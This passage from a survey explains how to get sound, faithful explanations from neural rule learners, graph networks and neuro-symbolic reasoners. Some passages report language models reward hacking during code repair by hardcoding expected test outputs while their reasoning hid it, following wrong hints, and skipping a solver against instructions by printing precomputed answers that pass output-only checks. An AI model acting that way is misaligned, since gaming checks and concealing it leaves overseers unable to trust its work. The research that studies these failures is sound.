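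However, MMDRUM cannot count. With the weights from the flu example, Alice's score would be 1 whether she had met one patient or many, so the model would never predict flu with a threshold of 1.5 and would predict it after one contact with a threshold of 0.5. MMDRUM also can't combine two conditions on the same pair, as in "someone born in a country and living there is a citizen of it". A less restricted version, SMDRUM, takes maxima within each sub-model but still adds up the sub-models' results. It can combine conditions, but finding all its rules can take exponential time.

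The loss in accuracy varied greatly. This table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that were correct with the share of correct facts that the model predicted. A perfect score is 100.

| Dataset | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL-995 V1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| WN18RR V1 | 74.8 | 71.0 | 68.4 |
| WN18RR V2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| WN18RR V3 | 43.4 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
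| WN18RR V4 | 72.9 | 67.3 | 63.4 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

On NELL-995 V1, every fact MMDRUM predicted was correct, but it found only 19% of the correct facts, compared with DRUM's 76%. SMDRUM did almost as well as DRUM there without counting paths, which suggests that adding up evidence from different sub-models mattered more. MMDRUM lost 6 to 14 points on the WN18RR datasets, which are taken from the dictionary database WordNet, but did better than DRUM on Family. The three versions scored within about 2 points of each other on the remaining datasets.

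Once people know the rules are sound, they can use them to find mistakes in the model. One of MMDRUM's highest-scoring rules on Family is that if X is the brother of Z, and Z is the brother of Y, then X is the brother of Y. If Tom and Sam are brothers, X and Y can both be Tom, with Sam as Z. Because the rule is sound for the model, the model must predict that Tom is his own brother.

Newer systems don't always come with such guarantees. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) learns rules with branches and loops as well as chains, but its authors report that turning the trained weights into definite rules generally lowers performance somewhat. One extracted rule makes X the niece of Y only if Y is X's aunt or uncle and also somebody's brother, which excludes every aunt. Johnson and colleagues think the weights were split between a rule for aunts and a rule for uncles. A reader can't tell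 from the extracted rule how the model itself treats aunts.

### Why negative weights cause trouble

Neural-LP is no longer among the most accurate systems. In *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026), where it serves as a baseline, it scored below NBFNet, a graph neural network. Graph neural networks give each item in the database a list of numbers and update it in several rounds, using the lists of the items linked to it:

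```
new(x) = σ( b + A·old(x) + Σ_c B_c · [sum of old(u) over all u linked to x by relation c] )
```

The matrices A and B_c and the list b contain the trained weights, and σ is a fixed function that never falls as its input rises.

If some of the network's weights are negative, a new fact can lower a score and cancel a prediction. Ordinary Datalog rules never lose a conclusion this way, because adding facts never invalidates a proof. With no negative weights, adding facts can't lower the network's scores either, which makes it possible to check a rule against all datasets at once.

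To check the rule "cold things are rough", a tester would give the network a dataset containing only "Erin is cold". If the network predicts that Erin is rough, it will also do so in any larger dataset that includes this fact. The same holds for any other name, since the network only receives the pattern of links and properties, so the rule is sound. If the network doesn't predict that Erin is rough, this dataset is a counterexample. For rules with several variables, the tester also has to try the cases where two variables stand for the same thing.

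In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) tested R-GCNs, a popular type of graph neural network that allows negative weights. They looked for outputs that extra facts could always push below the threshold. Suppose meeting vaccinated people lowers the score for "Alice has flu" without limit. Enough vaccinated contacts will then cancel the prediction whatever else the dataset contains, so no rule that concludes "X has flu" can be sound. In every R-GCN they trained the standard way, all the outputs had this property, so none of the networks had any sound Datalog rules.

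Morris and colleagues designed easy datasets by adding the consequences of known rules to existing data. In one, most of the examples followed from rules of the simplest kind, "if X has relation R to Y, then X has relation S to Y". Even on this dataset, the standard network reached 99.66% accuracy without learning any sound rules. When they set negative weights to zero throughout training, accuracy was 99.67%, and 98% of the rules used to build the dataset were sound for the network.

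The restriction can also reduce accuracy. Another dataset included rules with exceptions, of the form "R leads to T, unless S". A network without negative weights can't represent exceptions, and accuracy fell from 89% to about 67%. Setting only some of the weights to zero gave results in between. One such network was about 70% accurate, and 30% of the exception-free rules used to build the dataset were sound for it.

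The paper's title makes the result seem worse than it is. A rule is sound only if the model follows it on every possible dataset, and the counterexamples can depend on adding huge numbers of links that no real database would contain. A standard network might follow a simple rule on all realistic data, but its accuracy doesn't establish that, and nobody could guarantee the rule to a user. Morris and colleagues suggest exploring looser definitions of soundness in future work.

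### Scoring functions and averages

The networks in the 2024 study could predict a link only between items that already appeared together in some fact. Many systems avoid this limit by feeding two items' lists of numbers into a scoring function. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, examined which of these functions allow the same rule check. RESCAL, for example, calculates

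```
score(R, x, y) = h · M_R · t
```

where h and t are the lists for x and y, and M_R is a matrix for the relation. If none of the numbers are negative, raising any number in h or t can't lower the score, so the check still works. It doesn't work for TransE, which measures a distance between h and t after a shift. Raising a number in one list can increase that distance, and no choice of weights prevents this.

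For networks that take the maximum over linked items, they prove that adding any suitable scoring function gives a system with an exactly equivalent Datalog program. For networks that take sums, they prove the same result for a narrower class of scoring functions that includes RESCAL, and the rules may again need "≠". The programs are finite, but finding one requires checking a huge number of candidate rules. Their experiments checked only rules with one or two conditions.

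Removing negative weights often improved accuracy. With RESCAL and maxima, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 91% on a dataset from Freebase, a general knowledge base, but fell from 92.7% to 88.6% on one of the datasets built from known rules. A model can have many sound rules and still make many wrong predictions. For one model with a different scoring function, 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules were sound because the model predicted almost everything. It found every correct fact, but only about half of its predictions were right.

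The theorem about maxima also shows a weakness in these models. If the rule "anyone who has met a person with a disease has that disease" is sound for a model, the model must also follow a looser rule, such as "if X has met someone, and someone has disease Y, then X has disease Y". When the model scores whether Alice has flu, the network calculates the lists for Alice and for flu separately, so the scoring function can't check that the person Alice met is the person with flu. A user shown only the first rule would think the model is much better than it is.

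Averaging creates a different problem, which *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) investigates. Many networks average over linked items instead of summing them. A new link can then lower a score by diluting the average, even without negative weights. One such network predicts a property for an item exactly when at least half of its neighbors have it. No formula of first-order logic can express "at least half", even though first-order logic is far more expressive than Datalog.

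Morris and Horrocks prove that, among ordinary rules, where extra facts never cancel a conclusion, only very simple ones can be sound for these networks. Suppose the rule "anyone who has met an ill person is at risk" is sound. Then it must hold for someone who has met one ill person and a million healthy ones. The average for that person is almost the same as for someone who has met only healthy people, so the network must predict that the second person is at risk too. The sound rule is therefore "anyone who has met anyone is at risk". A sound rule can mention an item's own properties and whether it has a certain kind of link, but it can't depend on what is at the other end of the link.

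Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if only one has useful rules. On a dataset built from rules like "if X is related to Y, then Y is related to X", the averaging network without negative weights was 100% accurate but had almost no sound rules of this simple kind. In the 2024 study, a network that used sums was also 100% accurate, and all the rules used to build the dataset were sound for it.

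### When exact rules are too long to read

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their exact rules may be hard to interpret because they have so many conditions. For any prediction by an averaging network without negative weights, Morris and Horrocks can construct a sound rule that describes everything within a fixed number of links of the item, including limits on how many neighbors it has. On a dataset about universities, these rules had an average of 25 conditions.

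A rule like this is certain to be sound, but it doesn't show which facts mattered. Highlighting an entire text has the same drawback, although it would get a perfect sufficiency score. Morris and Horrocks therefore looked for a simpler sound rule first, and used the full description only if they found none. This reduced the average number of conditions to 11, and a simpler rule was enough for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

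Eleven conditions are still a lot for someone who wants to know why a system turned them down. A shorter approximate rule may be easier to follow, but it can be wrong, as in the flu example, where the short rule fails for anyone who has met exactly one patient. Where the soundness check works, a safer way to shorten a rule is to remove one condition at a time and repeat the check. Length matters less to an engineer, who can have a program search thousands of rules for a condition that shouldn't be there.

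Some of the most useful exact rules are very short. On the university data, Morris and Horrocks found an average of two sound rules with no conditions, and on a Freebase dataset they found 29. One of the university rules was that everything is a publication. The network had learned it because publications in that dataset have no incoming links. The network's accuracy on the test data was 91.5%, which did not reveal the problem.

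## Reasoners that compute the answer from a chain of neural steps

Instead of extracting rules from a finished model, researchers can design a system that has to write a proof trace first and then take its answer from that trace. They often describe such systems as faithful by construction. The argument for this claim has five premises:

1. The system computes its answer from the trace and nothing else.
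2. Each step does what it says. If the trace presents a conclusion as the result of applying a rule to certain facts, the system reached it that way.
3. The formal problem means the same as the question.
4. The symbols mean what their names say.
5. The text shown to the user is the trace.

If all five premises are true, the user sees an accurate record of how the system reached its answer. Premises 3 and 5 matter in systems that translate a question into logic or a proof back into words. Premise 4 matters in systems that learn what their symbols stand for, for instance from photographs. Some systems do neither because they reason entirely in English, using a neural network for each step. For them, the argument depends on premises 1 and 2.

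### Three designs that limit what each network sees

ProofWriter, by Tafjord and colleagues, comes in two versions. The all-at-once version receives the facts, the rules and the question, and writes its answer followed by the whole proof. Because the answer comes first, the proof can't influence it.

In the iterative version, the network receives the facts and rules but not the question. It outputs one conclusion that can be reached with a single rule, then the rule and facts it supposedly used. A program adds this conclusion to the facts and runs the network again, repeating until the network outputs "None". For the Erin puzzle, the first run should produce "Erin is rough", the second "Erin is quiet" and the third "None". For training, Tafjord and colleagues turned a puzzle with three conclusions into four examples, one for each conclusion and one for stopping.

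An ordinary text search then looks for "Erin is quiet" among the conclusions. If it finds the sentence, the answer is "true", and the program assembles the proof from the recorded steps. If it finds "Erin is not quiet", the answer is "false". If it finds neither, the answer is "false" under a closed-world assumption and "unknown" under an open-world one.

Selection-Inference, by Creswell and Shanahan, uses the question to choose premises but not to draw conclusions from them. A language model called the selector takes the question, the context and any earlier conclusions, and outputs the labels of the sentences to use next. A program replaces the labels with the sentences themselves, so the selector cannot invent premises. A second language model, the inference model, receives only these sentences and writes a conclusion, which the program adds to the context for the next round.

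One of their science questions is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selector picks the statements that a runway is a pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways, and the inference model outputs the conclusion that an airport runway is a pathway for airplanes. The selector then adds the statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and the inference model outputs the conclusion that more runways usually mean less congestion at an airport.

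A third language model, the halter, decides when to stop and gives the answer. On science questions, it works in two stages. It first takes the question and the latest conclusion, and outputs whether it can answer. If it can, it then takes the conclusion and the answer options, without the question, and picks the option closest to the conclusion, which in this case is "increasing the number of runways at the airport". On logic puzzles, it uses a single stage that takes the question and the latest conclusion.

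FaiRR, by Sanyal and colleagues, splits the choice of premises between two networks. The first chooses a rule or stops the process, and the second chooses the facts to go with the rule. A third network, the composer, writes a conclusion from the rule and facts. When the process stops, a text search finds the answer, as in iterative ProofWriter.

| System and network | Sees the question? | What else it sees | What it outputs |
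|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, all at once | Yes | All facts and rules | The answer, then a proof |
| ProofWriter, iterative | No | All facts, rules and earlier conclusions | A conclusion, then its premises |
| Selection-Inference: selector | Yes | All facts, rules and earlier conclusions | Labels of the chosen sentences |
| Selection-Inference: inference model | No | The chosen sentences | A conclusion |
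| Selection-Inference: halter, puzzles | Yes | The latest conclusion | True, false or unknown |
| Selection-Inference: halter, science, stage 1 | Yes | The latest conclusion | Whether it can answer |
| Selection-Inference: halter, science, stage 2 | No | The latest conclusion and the answer options | The answer |
| FaiRR: rule selector | Yes | All facts, rules and earlier conclusions | A rule, or a signal to stop |
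| FaiRR: fact selector | Yes | The chosen rule, all facts and earlier conclusions | The chosen facts |
| FaiRR: composer | No | The chosen rule and facts | A conclusion |

### How the systems performed

These experiments date from 2020 to 2022, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show the benefits and drawbacks of each restriction.

ProofWriter handled proofs longer than those in its training better when it worked one step at a time. After training on puzzles of up to three steps, the iterative version got 98.9% of answers and 87.8% of proofs right on five-step puzzles, compared with 72.9% and 27.4% for the all-at-once version. On proofs of lengths seen in training, the all-at-once version did about as well or slightly better.

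Tafjord and colleagues also gave the all-at-once version each step of its own proofs as a separate question. In an open-world test with five-step puzzles, 35.1% of its proofs were correct, but its answers confirmed every step in only 16.4%. It answered one-step questions almost perfectly, so the unconfirmed proofs probably cited the right facts and rules but contained a wrong intermediate conclusion.

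Selection-Inference's clearest benefit was that it almost never invented premises. Creswell and Shanahan tested it on science questions with irrelevant sentences mixed into the context. They compared it with Proof + Answer and with "Proof Only", in which a single model writes the proof and the halter reads the answer from the proof's last conclusion. Proof Only and Selection-Inference also used a search that kept the partial traces another network scored highest.

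| System | Correct answers | Problems with invented premises |
|---|---|---|
| Proof + Answer | 7.8% | 60% |
| Proof Only, with search | 76.2% | 40% |
| Selection-Inference, with search | 72.9% | 0% |

Restricting the networks lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points compared with Proof Only, but Proof Only's output contained made-up facts in 40% of the problems. On the logic puzzles, the restriction made little difference because none of the systems produced many made-up premises. Search mattered more, raising Selection-Inference's accuracy on five-step puzzles from 38.4% to 63.4%.

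On ordinary puzzles, FaiRR got 99.2% of answers right and iterative ProofWriter got 99.8%. FaiRR's advantage was mostly in handling unfamiliar names. When Sanyal and colleagues replaced the names with ones absent from the training data, FaiRR fell to 96.8% and ProofWriter to 89.6%. With new adjectives instead of new names, ProofWriter did about a point better than FaiRR.

### Can the answer bypass the trace?

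In iterative ProofWriter and FaiRR, an engineer can check premise 1 by reading the code for the text search. Deleting "Erin is quiet" from the list of conclusions changes the answer because the search no longer finds it. This stage uses no neural network, so knowledge stored in a network's weights can't override the trace.

Some answers have no trace to check, though. In one of Tafjord and colleagues' test sets, about 40% of the questions had no proof. Both systems should answer such questions with "false" or "unknown" because the search finds nothing, but those answers are justified only if the networks derived everything relevant before stopping. Sanyal and colleagues examined 50 errors from each system and found that stopping too soon caused 80% of FaiRR's and 50% of ProofWriter's. A user who sees "unknown" and no proof can't tell whether no proof exists or the system missed it.

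A different problem arises when the selector is given the question, because it may settle on an answer and then choose premises to suit it. This would do little harm in the Erin puzzle, where the facts and rules support only one answer. But suppose the text contains evidence on both sides, such as "cold people are usually quiet" and "tall people are usually loud". A selector that associates the name Erin with quietness could pick only the sentences about coldness. The inference model would then conclude that Erin is probably quiet, and the trace would record each step correctly but not show why the system ignored her height. The selector in Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example did the same.

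This does not violate premise 1, because the question affects the answer only through the trace. Foutter and colleagues describe a stricter condition for driving systems, in which each stage depends only on the stage before it. In terms of questions and answers, it is:

```
P(trace, answer | question)
   = P(step 1 | question) × P(step 2 | step 1) × ... × P(answer | last step)
```

A selector that kept consulting the question would fail this condition, and so would almost any system that solves the Erin puzzle in the usual way. After deriving "Erin is rough", such a system has to go back to the text to find "rough things are quiet", unless its first step copied out every fact and rule it might need later.

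Iterative ProofWriter avoids the problem by withholding the question, but it then has to derive everything it can. Puzzles in the hardest set had an average of about ten possible conclusions, most of them irrelevant to any one question. FaiRR uses the question to choose its steps and was 3.5 times faster. A selector trained jointly with the network it feeds can learn to encode the answer in its choices. Selection-Inference and FaiRR reduce this risk by training each network separately on correct proofs, which gives the selector no reward for encoding the answer.

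Selection-Inference is harder to check than the other two because a neural network gives its final answer. On science questions, the halter isn't given the question when it chooses an option, but it could still favor whichever option fits its general knowledge. Even with a correct proof, it chose the right option only 88.8% of the time. So a user who has checked every step should also check that the answer matches the last step.

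On logic puzzles, the halter's input does include the question. Creswell and Shanahan considered this safe because every statement in the data also appears in negated form, so the question alone gives no clue to the answer. Their test with the facts deleted suggests a remaining weakness. Selection-Inference declined to answer 69.7% of those puzzles, got 29.5% right, and got less than 1% wrong. If it had been guessing, about half of its answers would have been wrong.

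The system must therefore have inferred the answer from the rules alone, although they could not prove it. The inference model may have treated a rule's conclusion as established, for example by turning "if the cat is cold, the dog is quiet" into "the dog is quiet", which would violate premise 2. Or the halter may have matched the question to a rule, which would violate premise 1 because the answer would not have come from the reasoning in the trace. The published figures don't show which happened.

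A newer method relies on an instruction instead of restricting the input. For the last step, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the model a prompt containing the question, some subquestions and their answers, and an instruction to use only those answers. Because the original question is still in the prompt, the design doesn't prevent the model from ignoring the instruction.

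### Training one model to use its written steps

*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) lists Selection-Inference as one of many ways to improve answers by using more computation on each question. Much recent work on faithfulness instead focuses on making a single language model depend on its own chain of thought. Nwadike and colleagues support this approach, arguing that researchers should measure and improve faithfulness rather than dismiss written reasoning because it is imperfect.

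One method is to reward a model when changing its reasoning changes its answer. *LIFT* (2025) replaces a step with a counterfactual statement and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

```
score for step i = log P(answer | question, original steps)
                 − log P(answer | question, steps with step i replaced)
```

It then trains the model to increase this score. If replacing "Erin is rough" with "Erin is smooth" makes "yes" much less likely, the step scores well. But a model that lost confidence after any change to the step would also score well, even if it didn't follow the step's content.

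Another method is Hase and Potts's Counterfactual Simulation Training, which *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes. It rewards a model for reasoning that helps a second model predict how the first would answer altered questions. This partly provides the comparison across inputs that standard training leaves out.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combine training with a restriction on what the model can see. For the Erin puzzle, their four kinds of training example would look like this:

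| Question | Written reasoning | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Is Erin quiet? | Original reasoning, ending in "quiet" | Yes |
| Is Erin quiet? | Altered reasoning, ending in "not quiet" | No |
| Is Erin quiet? (with a hint that the answer is no) | Original reasoning | Yes |
| None | Original reasoning | Yes |

In the last three kinds, the model learns only to produce the answer, so it doesn't learn to write the altered reasoning. When the trained model answers a new question, it first writes its reasoning normally. The system then sets the attention weights from the answer to the question to zero, so the model can't look back at the question while writing the answer.

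To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, and separately changed the question while keeping the reasoning. If the answer depends on the reasoning, the dots should often change it and the new question should not. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on easy science questions:

| Version | Accuracy | Answer changed with dots | Answer changed with a new question |
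|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Blocked attention only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |

Blocking attention accounts for most of the improvement. The result with dots is unsurprising, because a model without access to the question or the reasoning has little to use except the answer options. The result with a new question is more informative, but it did not hold on yes-or-no questions. There, the system had to leave the statement being judged visible, and changing the question altered the answer in 48% of cases, compared with 38% for the original model. Some of those changes may be appropriate. For example, if the reasoning shows that Erin is quiet and the question becomes "Is Erin loud?", the answer should change.

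Blocking attention also leaves an indirect route from the question to the answer. The model computes its internal values for the reasoning while it can still see the question, so those values can carry information that isn't in the text of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tried removing the question and giving the model only the text of its reasoning, but accuracy and faithfulness scores both got worse. This stricter setup is closer to Selection-Inference and FaiRR, where the network that draws a conclusion receives only text.

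*Faithfulness as Information Flow* changes only the training, so the finished model can still use the question freely. In its most consistent method, reinforcement learning directly updates the model's weights only through its processing of the reasoning text. One experiment rewarded models for repairing code so that it passed visible tests. The models learned to cheat by writing tables of the expected outputs, which passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. The reasoning almost never revealed the cheating after standard training. It revealed the cheating much more often after training with the new method, but the models still cheated.

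The benefit carried over to a kind of hint that the model had not seen in training. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on ordinary mathematics problems, then tested it with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as a model trained in the standard way, but when it did, its reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time. The standard model's rate fell during training. The method therefore made the reasoning more informative but did not prevent the model from bypassing it.

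Foutter and colleagues trained a driving system to produce consistent traces, using a second network to judge whether the scene, the reasoning and the planned path agreed. On German roads, 61.4% of its traces were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a system trained only to predict the path accurately, but its path errors were about 4% larger. Gemini, a Google model, had labelled the second network's training data and also judged the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. In about five of 66 scenes with artificial hazards, such as a falling cyclist, the system's reasoning and path both responded correctly, compared with about three for each of the other systems. That difference is too small to show that consistent reasoning makes driving safer.

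### Does each step do what it says?

Sanyal and colleagues tested premise 2 for iterative ProofWriter, using puzzles the network had got wrong. They cut each puzzle down to its essential sentences, then gradually restored the rest. Given "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", the network correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When they added "Steve is blue", it concluded that Dave is quiet, and cited the rule and the sentence about Chris.

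Nobody called Dave appears in that puzzle. The conclusion changed because of the sentence about Steve, which the proof didn't cite, so the proof left out something the network used. This is one of a few examples the researchers picked from puzzles with unfamiliar names, so it shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

An uncited sentence can't affect FaiRR's composer or the inference model in Selection-Inference, because neither receives it. Either model can still produce a conclusion that doesn't follow from its input. If the composer received "Erin is cold" and "cold things are rough" but wrote "Erin is smooth", the step would be invalid. But the trace would show exactly what the composer had received and written, so a user could catch the mistake.

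The inference model's accuracy depends on the material. On logic puzzles, it wrote the correct conclusion at least 99.9% of the time when it had the right premises. On science questions, only 64% of its conclusions were close enough to the reference answer by an automatic similarity score, though some of the others may have been valid but worded differently. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that they can't guarantee every step and that two unrelated premises may lead to a nonsensical conclusion. Their search filters out some bad steps, but the network that scores the steps also makes mistakes.

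Current models also make mistakes when they check individual steps. *GRACE* (2026) tests whether they can find steps that misuse the given text or draw a bad inference. The model Gemma-4-31B averaged an F1 score of 77.5 out of 100 when it labelled all the steps of a trace at once, and 67.3 when it judged them one at a time.

Even a valid step may not have come from applying the stated rule. The composer might produce "Erin is rough" when given "Erin is cold" because the two words often appeared together in training. One test would be to change the rule to "cold things are smooth" and see whether the conclusion changes. Sanyal and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by testing FaiRR on adjectives that were not in its training puzzles. It still got 96.7% of answers right, so it can't have relied mainly on memorized pairs of adjectives.

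Defenders of these designs can reply that the claim of faithfulness applies to the system, not to each component. Nobody calls a Datalog proof unfaithful for not describing the computer's circuits. Similarly, a trace from FaiRR can accurately record which sentences led to which conclusion without explaining the composer's weights. Creswell and Shanahan make this kind of claim when they argue that their system's traces are valid if each step is correct.

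The reply is convincing for small inference steps, where the user can see everything the network received and check the conclusion, but less convincing for the choice of premises. On five-step puzzles, Selection-Inference without search was right only 38.4% of the time, although the inference model was nearly perfect when it had the right premises and the halter was perfect when it had a correct proof. Most failures must therefore have started with the selector. The trace would show an engineer which sentences the selector chose, but not why. With a Datalog program, the engineer could read the code that decides which rule to apply next.

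## Reasoners that hand the proof to a symbolic engine

A language model can translate the question into a program or a set of formulas. A symbolic engine, such as a Datalog interpreter or a theorem prover, then computes the answer, so a neural network doesn't have to draw each inference.

### From question to code to answer

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model write a mixture of plain-English comments and code, which an interpreter then ran. One of their questions is how many cars are in a parking lot that starts with three if two more arrive. The output looks roughly like this:

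```
# 1. How many cars are there at the start?
start = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive?
arriving = 2
# 3. How many are there now? (depends on 1 and 2)
answer = start + arriving
```

Lyu and colleagues argue that this chain is guaranteed to be a faithful explanation because the interpreter gets the answer by running it. They don't extend the claim to the translation step, where the language model writes the chain. The guarantee also covers only the code, since the program would still print 5 if the second comment asked how many cars leave.

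The engine does more of the reasoning for some questions than for others. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, the language model itself supplies the densities of pears and water and writes them as Datalog facts, so the engine only has to compare two numbers. The code accurately shows that the answer came from this comparison, but the densities came from the model's weights.

Several similar systems appeared in 2023. Logic-LM (Pan, Albalak and colleagues) matches four types of problem with four types of solver. LINC translates a text into first-order logic, passes the formulas to the theorem prover Prover9, and takes a majority vote over several translations.

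*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into parsing the question, planning the steps and executing them. A language model that writes Python must both parse and plan, because it has to put the calculations in order. In SatLM, the language model only states the conditions, such as x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and the solver finds that x = 2 and y = 1. SatLM got 69.4% of arithmetic problems that require systems of equations right, compared with 43.4% for a model that wrote programs. The two did about equally well on ordinary school problems.

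Premise 1 (the answer comes only from the trace) and premise 2 (each step performs the inference it states) are easier to defend here than for chains of neural steps. The engine receives only the code, so the name "Erin" in the original question can't affect its answer. It also applies rules exactly, so changing "cold things are rough" to "cold things are smooth" would always change the conclusion.

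The engine's proof is a faithful record of how the system got its answer, even if the language model mistranslates the question and the proof is therefore about a different one. Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful as long as the formalization is correct, but faithfulness, as the term is used here, doesn't require a correct formalization.

### Answers worked out before the code

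Many current language models write a long chain of thought before they write any code, so they can solve the problem first and put the solution in the program. A Datalog program for the Erin question could then consist of one line:

```
quiet(erin).
```

The engine would answer "yes", and its proof would be just the line of the program stating that Erin is quiet. Premise 1 would hold, since deleting that line would change the answer. But the reasoning would have happened in the chain of thought, where nothing guarantees that it is valid or that the written steps produced the answer.

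Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how often this happens. They gave three models 100 problems from each of four datasets, covering meeting schedules, logic puzzles and block stacking, and told the models to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of 2,000 responses, the models still did some of the solver's work in their chain of thought by trying out or ruling out values, and they usually reached a complete answer there.

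Most of the programs then solved the problem again from scratch. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163, or about 9%, took something from the earlier answer. The difference matters most when that answer was wrong:

| What the program did with the earlier answer | Number of programs | Correct when the earlier answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Printed it | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Fixed some of its decisions in the code | 88 | 1 of 13 |
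| Searched in an order that favored it | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searched independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

The usual test checks only the output, so all 26 programs that just printed a correct earlier answer passed. A printed answer is easy to spot in the code, but a decision buried in a long program is harder to notice. Of the 84 programs classified as independent, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the chain of thought. They may have repeated a misreading of the question, although Amonkar and colleagues note that the language model they used to classify the programs may have missed subtler copying.

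Warning the models not to solve the problem in advance reduced how often they did so by only about a quarter. Forty of the 47 programs that printed an answer came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on one task in Python. The warnings almost eliminated these, but programs with some decisions fixed in the code remained.

Hiding the values worked much better. For the scheduling problems, the researchers replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", and the program received the real values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the text in which the models did the solver's work, without reducing accuracy. The method suits problems whose values can be separated from their structure, but the researchers tested it on only two of the models. The study also leaves out the leading closed models because their developers don't release complete chains of thought.

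### When the code fails to run

A solver can't return an answer if the code contains a syntax error. If Logic-LM can't repair the code, it answers with an ordinary chain of thought, so premise 1 is false for that question.

On hard questions, the fallback can supply most of the answers. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 231 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Before repairs, only 32.6% of its formalizations ran, and 60% of those gave the right answer. The solver therefore correctly answered about 20% of the questions, but the published accuracy was 43%, so more than half of the correct answers came from the fallback.

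In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) report results on this test for several systems, with and without the fallback. One is CLOVER, a 2025 system. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes it as translating simple sentences and combining them according to their logical structure.

| System | Language model | Solver only | With the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM | GPT-4 | 19.6% | 43.0% |
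| CLOVER | GPT-4o | 46.8% | 62.8% |
| Draft-and-Prune | GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.8% |

In Ni and colleagues' Draft-and-Prune system, the language model drafts 20 plans and writes a program for each. The system keeps only the programs that make exactly one answer option correct and takes a vote among them. With GPT-4, discarding the other programs raised accuracy from 45% to 78%.

Voting makes the explanation less complete. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) ran LINC with ten translations of each problem and excluded those with errors from the vote. Suppose one translation of the Erin question fails, six lead to "yes" and three lead to "no". A proof from one of the six explains only that translation's vote. A faithful explanation of the final answer would also have to include the six-to-three count.

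A system can instead decline to answer when the solver fails. SatLM's solver reports whether the formulas contain an error, contradict each other or allow more than one answer, and the system can abstain in all three cases. If it does, every answer it gives comes from the solver. A developer who wants to keep the fallback could label each answer with its source, so that users know which ones have a proof.

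The solver no longer always improves accuracy. In tests by Ni and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5, a newer language model, answered 95.7% of the law-school questions correctly with an ordinary chain of thought and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune. For a model this strong, the main reason to use a solver is that people can inspect and rerun its work.

### From a verdict to a proof

Even when the code runs, a solver may return only "true", a list of values or "unsatisfiable". *Neuro-Symbolic Integration Brings Causal and Reliable Reasoning Proofs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such solvers as black boxes and presents CaRing, a system that turns the solver's run into a readable proof.

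CaRing's language model translates the question into Prolog, a logic programming language closely related to Datalog. Prolog works backwards from the question. Ordinarily, it returns an answer without a proof, so CaRing runs the code through a meta-interpreter, which is a short Prolog program that executes other Prolog programs. To prove a statement, the meta-interpreter finds a rule with that conclusion, proves each of the rule's conditions in the same way, and attaches those proofs to the statement. For the Erin question, it would build this:

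```
quiet(erin)
   because rough(erin)
      because cold(erin)
         because the program states it
```

The meta-interpreter builds the proof as it derives the answer, so there is no separate derivation that the proof could misrepresent.

CaRing also prevents the endless loops that ordinary Prolog can enter when one rule defines "parent" in terms of "offspring" and another defines "offspring" in terms of "parent". It first looks for short proofs and then allows longer ones, up to a depth of 20. If it finds nothing, a user can conclude only that the program has no proof within that limit.

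The first version of the paper, from 2023, compares CaRing with an ordinary chain of thought, using a language model with 34 billion weights for both. To score a proof, Yang and colleagues treat it as a diagram of statements joined by arrows and compare it with a reference proof:

```
similarity = 1 − (fewest edits that turn one diagram into the other)
                 / (number of statements and arrows in the larger diagram)
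```

A proof scores zero if the answer is wrong.

| Questions | Correct answers, chain of thought | Correct answers, CaRing | Proof similarity, chain of thought | Proof similarity, CaRing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles like the Erin one | 56.5% | 98.1% | 24.1% | 83.2% |
| School arithmetic | 35.2% | 42.2% | 13.0% | 22.9% |

Language models have improved greatly since then, so the accuracy comparison is dated. The similarity scores are also weak evidence about faithfulness. Even when CaRing got arithmetic problems right, its proofs averaged only about 54% similarity to the reference proofs. Its proofs still recorded what the engine did, but the language model may have divided the problems into different steps from those in the references.

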